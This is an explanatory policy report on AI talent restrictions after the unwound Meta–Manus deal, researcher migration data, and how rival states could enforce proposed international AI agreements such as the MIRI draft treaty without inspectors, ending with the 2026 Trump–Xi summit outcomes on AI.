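Manus is an AI agent, a program that independently does tasks such as browsing and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion.

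In March 2026 China's planning commission summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and then told them not to leave the country. Both lived in Singapore. Moving the company had put it under another government's law, but Chinese officials could still stop the founders at the border once they had travelled back to China.

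On 27 April the commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again, with its founding team still in charge (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). Later that month it was hiring a team to build products for China (Global Times, *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*).

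Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, published in December, calls the bar on the founders temporary but gives no end date.

Beijing got the outcome it wanted without proving a theft or sending an inspector to Singapore. It also had some influence over Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. The two sides could separate shares, data and staff, but Meta's engineers would keep what they had learned from months with the product.

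### Where AI researchers train and work

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traces 10,280 authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. It defines a researcher's origin as the country where they earned their first degree.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
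| Researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |

Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* puts the number of Chinese-trained researchers in the sample at 5,903 and the number working in China at about 4,100. Of the Chinese-trained group, 31%, or about 1,830 people, work abroad. If all of them had stayed, China's pool would be about 45% larger, which is a rough estimate of the most that a restriction could achieve. But Beijing would have had to stop them from leaving years ago, when many were students with no secrets to protect.

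The United States has proportionally about as much to lose from an entry ban. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Carnegie reports that the share has since risen by four percentage points. If the figures are comparable, about 42% of the roughly 3,500 people in the sample who work in the United States, or nearly 1,500 researchers, graduated from Chinese universities.

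Since 2020 the United States has had a partial ban, refusing entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's military. Carnegie lists tighter visa rules and the growth of China's AI industry among the likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay at home. China's retention rate rose from 57% to 69%, a difference of about 700 people in the 2025 sample. China's travel approvals can explain little of this rise, since they began only in 2026 and covered a small group.

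Researchers already in the United States mostly stay, but fewer are arriving. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. Fortune (2026) cites a Stanford report that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017.

An American ban also does not affect people who never wanted to come to the United States. The Hoover Institution found that over half of the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and the length of their stay made no meaningful difference to whether they returned.

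The NeurIPS data are limited because they depend on authors keeping their online profiles up to date, and because many of the people who train the most advanced models no longer publish. Dependence on Chinese-trained staff varies between companies. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) cites a leaked list in which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and an analysis by *The Economist* in which 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

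### What a border officer cannot see

A ban on movement can't recover what an engineer has already taught colleagues, but it can delay the spread of the engineer's other knowledge. Published papers still cross borders. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a researcher at Singapore's RSIS as saying that "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning practical skill that people learn by working together and seldom write down.

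That delay is more useful when the skill goes out of date quickly. A method for training language models may be common knowledge within a year, so keeping an engineer at home for that long removes much of the advantage of hiring them. Lithography changes more slowly, which is presumably why recruiters were willing to pay so much for retired ASML staff.

Remote work gets round border controls, because a foreign company can use engineers who never leave China. Hindustan Times describes a Singapore-registered AI company, led by Chinese and Singaporean citizens, whose contractors in Chengdu do most of the engineering. Employers can also be deceived about who their workers are or where they are. American prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing AI secrets. North Korean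 workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of American companies, which thought they were hiring Americans.

Ding is a Chinese citizen, but nationality is a poor way to find people like him. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 of the roughly 1,500 Chinese-trained researchers in the American sample would pass on secrets. Excluding all 1,500 would remove seven or eight leakers and more than 1,490 people who would have done nothing wrong. It would also miss leakers outside that group. In August 2025, for example, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with taking secrets to help Tokyo Electron, a supplier from a friendly country, Japan.

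From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage. It ended the programme after several cases against academics had collapsed, and conceded that the name had created a perception of bias. The fear the programme caused may have encouraged some scientists to take their skills to China.

### Rights to leave and to work

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights says that everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right by law where necessary for national security. The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty, said in 1999 that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so the committee can't hear a complaint from a DeepSeek engineer.

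The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case in 2006. Russia had refused a passport to Bartik, a former employee of a rocket-design bureau, because he knew secrets. The court ruled as it did partly because he could have passed them on without going abroad. That reasoning is stronger now that an engineer can send a file in seconds, though it applies less to tacit skill, which depends on working with other people.

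Chinese lawyers and commentators defend the new regulation as limited. Song and Guan say it aims to balance openness and security. A columnist quoted by Asia Times argues that "may endanger" lets officials act before any harm is done, and that a person barred from leaving is not under arrest. But someone who loses a job offer abroad because of a suspicion still suffers considerable harm, and may not be told the reason.

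A different objection applies to restrictions on employment: an engineer's skills may be worth little outside one industry. Governments answer that they are protecting particular technologies and that people remain free to do other work. The American rule allows licences, and BIS narrowed the rule after a year. Taiwan requires travel approval for people who accepted public money for sensitive research. These defences are stronger when people knew the conditions before taking the job. China reportedly required travel approval for people who had joined private companies without expecting to need it, and later for their children.

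### Pay, visas and research posts

Recruitment offers need much less enforcement than restrictions, because people accept them willingly. China has run recruitment programmes for scientists since 2006. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that more than 90% of Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with about 83% of more recent graduates. The programmes probably explain only part of this drop, since Chinese universities and companies also became much better places to work.

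The prospect of more money abroad can also undermine a government's efforts to keep talent. The bosses of the Singapore company with engineers in Chengdu think American investors would value it at ten to fifteen times its value in China. A research grant won't match that, which may be why Beijing has turned to restrictions. Ma, who directs Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, and he has urged Washington to revoke its 2020 limits on Chinese graduate students.

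A few people would sell secrets however much they earned, and no offer can stop them, so a government that fears one particular leak has a reason to use a ban. But bans on a whole profession cause harm later. Several recent arrivals in Singapore told Hindustan Times that they would not go back to China because of the reported restrictions on relatives. Bloomberg's report suggests that engineers with international ambitions may now leave earlier in their careers, before officials have any reason to put them on a list.

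## 2025 to 2026: proposed AI agreements and enforcement by rivals

Governments have so far restricted chips, weights and engineers mainly through their own laws and pressure on trading partners. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would go much further, and most of these rely on inspectors. Without inspectors, a rival state could still enforce some of the commitments, though not the strictest ones.

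### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building an AI system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

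The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The council would approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Article III requires the council to decide by consensus, so on its face either power could block an inspection of itself.

Members would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Large data centres could stay in place under their existing owners. Members would give the technical body a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

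The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less compute than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could veto such a run anywhere in the coalition.

Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from both the United States and China, because a state could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave. Most of the draft's other rules limit what a state may own or do, regardless of its suppliers.

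The research limits cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as better AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned part of this research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues think this oversight is manageable because the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical.

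Members would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the project by other means. Gathering chips in known places would also make them easier for members to disable.

### What is left without inspectors

| Rule in the MIRI draft | How the draft checks it | What a rival could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips in declared sites | Inspectors compare the chips with a register | Look for large undeclared sites by satellite |
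| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors and devices monitor what the chips are doing | Rely on spies and informers |
| No chip sales to non-members | The technical body approves and tracks transfers | Refuse its own sales and watch other sellers |
| No banned research | Interviews and auditors | Follow publications, job changes and informers |

Without an inspection body, the ban on sales to non-members would hold up best, because each supplier state can enforce it on its own companies. The training limit would be weakened most. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days, so a rival would have less than two weeks to find a fairly small site and establish what it was being used for.

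Other proposals set looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits on training: the MIRI draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table below applies MIRI's assumptions about chip speed to each limit.

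| Proposal | Training banned above | Time to reach the limit with 1,000 hidden H100s | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 days | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 months | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 32 years | 3.2 years |

A rival without inspectors has a reasonable chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because cheating would require either a very large site or many years. But a looser limit also permits more powerful models, which is why MIRI's limit is so strict.

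Better training methods would also make a loose limit harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁷ FLOP would take a ninth as much, and 10,000 hidden H100s could train it in a little over four months. To keep preventing such training, the parties would have to lower the limit and the rival would have to find smaller sites. The research ban is meant to slow the fall in required compute, but it is one of the hardest rules to check from outside.

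If Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement had no international agency to certify importers' AI regulation, the exporting states would have to judge that regulation themselves, and the agreement would work much like the American licensing system.

### What a rival can detect

Three verification reports from 2025 list many of the same tools. They are Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, all three include satellites, human intelligence and whistleblower protection, which a rival can use without the suspected state's permission. All three also include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and chip-monitoring devices, which require access.

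| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Nobody's | Large data centres |
| Intercepted messages and hacking | Nobody's | Potentially all five: chip shipments, data centres, training runs, copied weights and recruited staff |
| Informers | A person with inside knowledge | The same five |
| Sales, customs and bank records | The seller, the bank or their governments | Chip shipments |
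| Aircraft and drones | The state that controls the airspace | Large data centres, in more detail |
| Electricity records | The power company | Large data centres |
| Chip registers and factory tracking | Manufacturers and owners | Missing or diverted chips |
| Inspectors, cameras and devices on chips | The data centre's owner and government | Training runs |
| Interviews with researchers | The researchers and usually their government | Recruited staff and banned research |

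No method in the table reliably detects copied weights. A spy or an informer might learn of a copy, but neither can confirm that no other copies exist.

The comparison also lists no specific measure for detecting illegal chip trade in any of the three reports, although all three proposals include tracking chip production and keeping a register of chip locations. This is a serious omission for enforcing a rule about suppliers, because smugglers in the American cases operated between the factory and the final user.

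Satellite images can reveal a site with about 10,000 H100s or more. Such a site draws around 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer's automatic classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

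A state could get around even these limits by hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

Counting chips helps to set an upper limit on how many could be missing. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for a thousand hidden sites of 1,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

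### The case for leaving enforcement to rivals

A coalition that controls chip production can deny chips to outsiders without inspecting anything on their territory, because it needs to watch only its own factories, exporters and customers. This could be enough to stop a country that has no advanced chip industry and would need tens of thousands of chips for a dangerous project. If the country got the chips anyway, satellites would have a good chance of finding the site.

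Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China could together persuade or pressure nearly every other state to join them, but that neither could do this alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, but that others might take a couple of years to catch up if both countries paused, even without global enforcement.

The same power over outsiders is of little use between the United States and China. China makes some of its own AI chips, so the United States cannot completely stop a Chinese project by refusing to sell it chips. The two would also have to trust each other's figures. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject a system that depends on voluntary declarations.

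Rivals can act without waiting for an international body to vote, and they have a strong motive to keep looking for violations. The MIRI draft makes use of this by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence efforts alongside the inspections.

### Why detection is often not enough

If a company in one country hires an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments can claim that the important part happened elsewhere. The MIRI draft therefore makes each government responsible for stopping the activity on its own territory. Under a narrower promise about where a state may buy chips, a rival would have to argue over which state was in breach.

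The evidence may also have an innocent explanation. A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a data centre, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Even if a rival knows that a building contains AI chips, they could be running a permitted chatbot or training a forbidden model. Inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables that are still fast enough to run a chatbot, but a rival outside the building could not do this.

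Better evidence is often harder to publish. An intercepted message might prove a purchase, but if it were published, the buyer would learn which line is monitored. Intelligence services also commonly forbid each other to pass on shared information without the original service's consent. An ally may therefore be asked to support sanctions without seeing the proof, and a sceptical one can refuse. The rival may reasonably decide to stay quiet and keep listening, although the buyer then goes unpunished.

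Governments can drop the penalty for a violation as part of a political bargain, even when the evidence is clear. The Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany for the sake of the Locarno treaties, and American chip controls are also open to negotiation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 President Trump suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A buyer that expects a restriction to end soon has less reason to fear the penalty for breaking it, but also more reason to wait for it to end.

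A government may also benefit from making an accusation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American AI laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official can sincerely believe this and still know that accusing a Chinese supplier would help American companies. A government that sells chips to a suspected cheat may instead be reluctant to accuse it, since it would lose a customer. In both cases, other states have reason to doubt the government's judgement.

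### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed a form of enforcement by rivals that requires no promise from the other side. They argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

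A rival would begin by spying on the project and could then use cyberattacks to disrupt training. If that failed, it could physically attack data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, to reduce the risk of a wider war.

Sabotage mainly removes the gain from cheating, so it has the weakness Iklé saw in responses that only restore the earlier situation. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, so after a cyberattack they can restart from the last good copy. Bombing a rival's data centre would be a much heavier penalty but might start a war, so the threat is hard to believe as a response to a small breach, such as the purchase of a few thousand forbidden chips.

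Critics concentrated on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned it in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A government retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack it can hardly miss, but a saboteur must act beforehand, based on an estimate of what another country's software will soon be able to do. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, made a similar case in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies could miss a decisive advance or misread what they saw.

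Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that their proposal does not depend on an exact match with nuclear deterrence and compares well with the alternatives. This is a fair answer to the complaint about the analogy but a weaker one to Arnold, because a state that cannot tell whether a rival is close to a breakthrough may attack a harmless project or wait too long.

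Inspection could make threats of this kind more credible. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues point out that a member could more easily monitor and disable chips gathered at declared sites, which would discourage states from breaking out of the agreement. Without declared sites, a state planning sabotage would first have to find its target. Attacks can also leave outsiders knowing less, as they did in Iran in 2025.

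### One promise, three inputs

Suppose a government promises a rival that it will not buy AI chips from a named company, but then secretly obtains 2,000 of that company's chips through a broker in another country.

The rival is unlikely to notice the data centre. If each chip uses about as much power as an H100, the site draws around 2 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to pick out reliably. The rival has a better chance of noticing the trade, through a shipping record, a bank transfer or a tip from a broker who feels cheated. An order for servers that fit only this company's chips would be another clue.

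A rival that obtains one of the chips can identify the manufacturer from the design and may be able to identify the first buyer from the serial number, but it then has to trace the chip through each resale. The accused government may say that a private firm bought the chips without its knowledge, or that it kept its promise because it bought from a broker and not from the manufacturer. The 1947 treaty with Finland avoided the second excuse by banning arms of German design as well as German origin.

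A rival that is nevertheless sure can cancel its own chip deliveries to the buyer, ask allies to do the same, or publish the evidence and risk losing the source. It may also do nothing because it needs the buyer's help on something else. If it demands that the buyer give up the chips, somebody has to count them. The MIRI draft requires witnesses when a member destroys chips, but without inspectors the buyer could hand over 1,500 and claim that there were never any more. The buyer can also keep using the chips during the dispute. Because they have a useful life of only a few years, a buyer that delays for two years keeps much of the benefit.

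Suppose the promise instead covers the company's model weights. If the company has published them, the buyer can download a copy without a broker or a payment. If they are secret, a thief can send them through computers in several countries. The company may notice the theft in its own records, or the rival may intercept a message about it. Otherwise, the first sign could be a product that answers questions much as the stolen model does, but the buyer could have produced that resemblance by distillation. If the model runs only inside a ministry, outsiders can't test it.

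The rival could punish the buyer in the same ways as before, but it could not get the weights back. The buyer could delete one copy in front of cameras and keep another. Scher and colleagues accept this problem for models already published, so their draft allows people to keep using them and limits only further training, to 10²³ FLOP. On their assumptions, 160 H100s would reach that limit in about a week. A site that small would be almost invisible from outside.

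A buyer that has promised not to hire the company's engineers may recruit ten of them through a front company. Former colleagues may hear about it, and the engineers may stop publishing or change their online profiles. These are weak signs, because many people at leading AI companies publish little anyway. Engineers who work from home will not appear in the buyer's visa records. Interviews might reveal the new job, but the engineers' own government would have to allow the interviews, and it may not be an ally of the rival.

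That government may be able to prosecute the engineers, but the rival can only punish the buyer, which will already have learned much of what it wanted. Paying engineers to do other work may be more effective. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that fewer would need to sell their skills to another weapons programme. Such a scheme does not require access to the country that wants to hire them.

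The table assigns invented probabilities to these steps and shows how large a penalty the buyer would have to expect for the deterrence condition to hold.

| | Chips | Weights | Hired team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival notices | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that it then blames the right party | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it then responds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overall chance of a response | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
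| Penalty needed to deter | More than 4 times the gain | More than 20 times | More than 10 times |

The figure for chips assumes that the rival also takes them away. If it could not, the penalty would have to exceed five times the gain, so taking the chips away helps less than one might expect. Detecting the purchase matters more, since inspectors who raised the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce the necessary penalty to less than twice the gain.

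A rival would find it hard to impose a penalty of 20 times the gain for copying model weights, and harder still to threaten one believably. It can instead try to make the weights less useful. Stolen weights and hired engineers are both less useful to a state without enough chips, so a rival with limited intelligence resources would probably do best to concentrate on chips. This helps less if the state already has plenty of chips it obtained lawfully.

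### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The United States and China discussed AI at summits in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November, but published no agreement resembling the MIRI draft. After the Beijing summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the leaders had discussed AI only lightly and that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology.

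At the September meeting, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), did not use that name. In it, Xi supported further dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, joint work against misuse, and human control of the technology.

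The best official record of the Shenzhen meeting is also Chinese. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout did not mention military AI, chips or verification. Xinhua's English text attributes the remarks on AI to Xi alone, although the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the readout as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. The only new joint commitment in Xinhua's text is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

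Bessent made the more specific claim to CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. When CNA reported on the meeting, the White House had not yet published its own readout. By contrast, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing.

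Bessent's account is plausible because it fits Xi's public remarks about human control, but it doesn't define "major" or "involved". A major operation might or might not include a drone strike, a cyberattack or a missile interception. A human could be involved by choosing a target, or merely by pressing a button when a computer recommends it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation.

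By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Outsiders would find it very hard to check compliance, because a missile follows the same path whether an officer or a program ordered the launch. Inspectors could examine software, training manuals and records of past decisions, but a military would be reluctant to show these to a rival and could change the software after the visit.

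Some of the September commitments are easier to check, because each government will know whether the dialogue has met and whether anyone answers a message sent through the safety channel. These checks would not show whether either government has limited its AI.

The summits produced no published promise about where either country may obtain chips, model weights or staff. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls without China's consent. According to VOA, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so an international inspection body looks unlikely under him.
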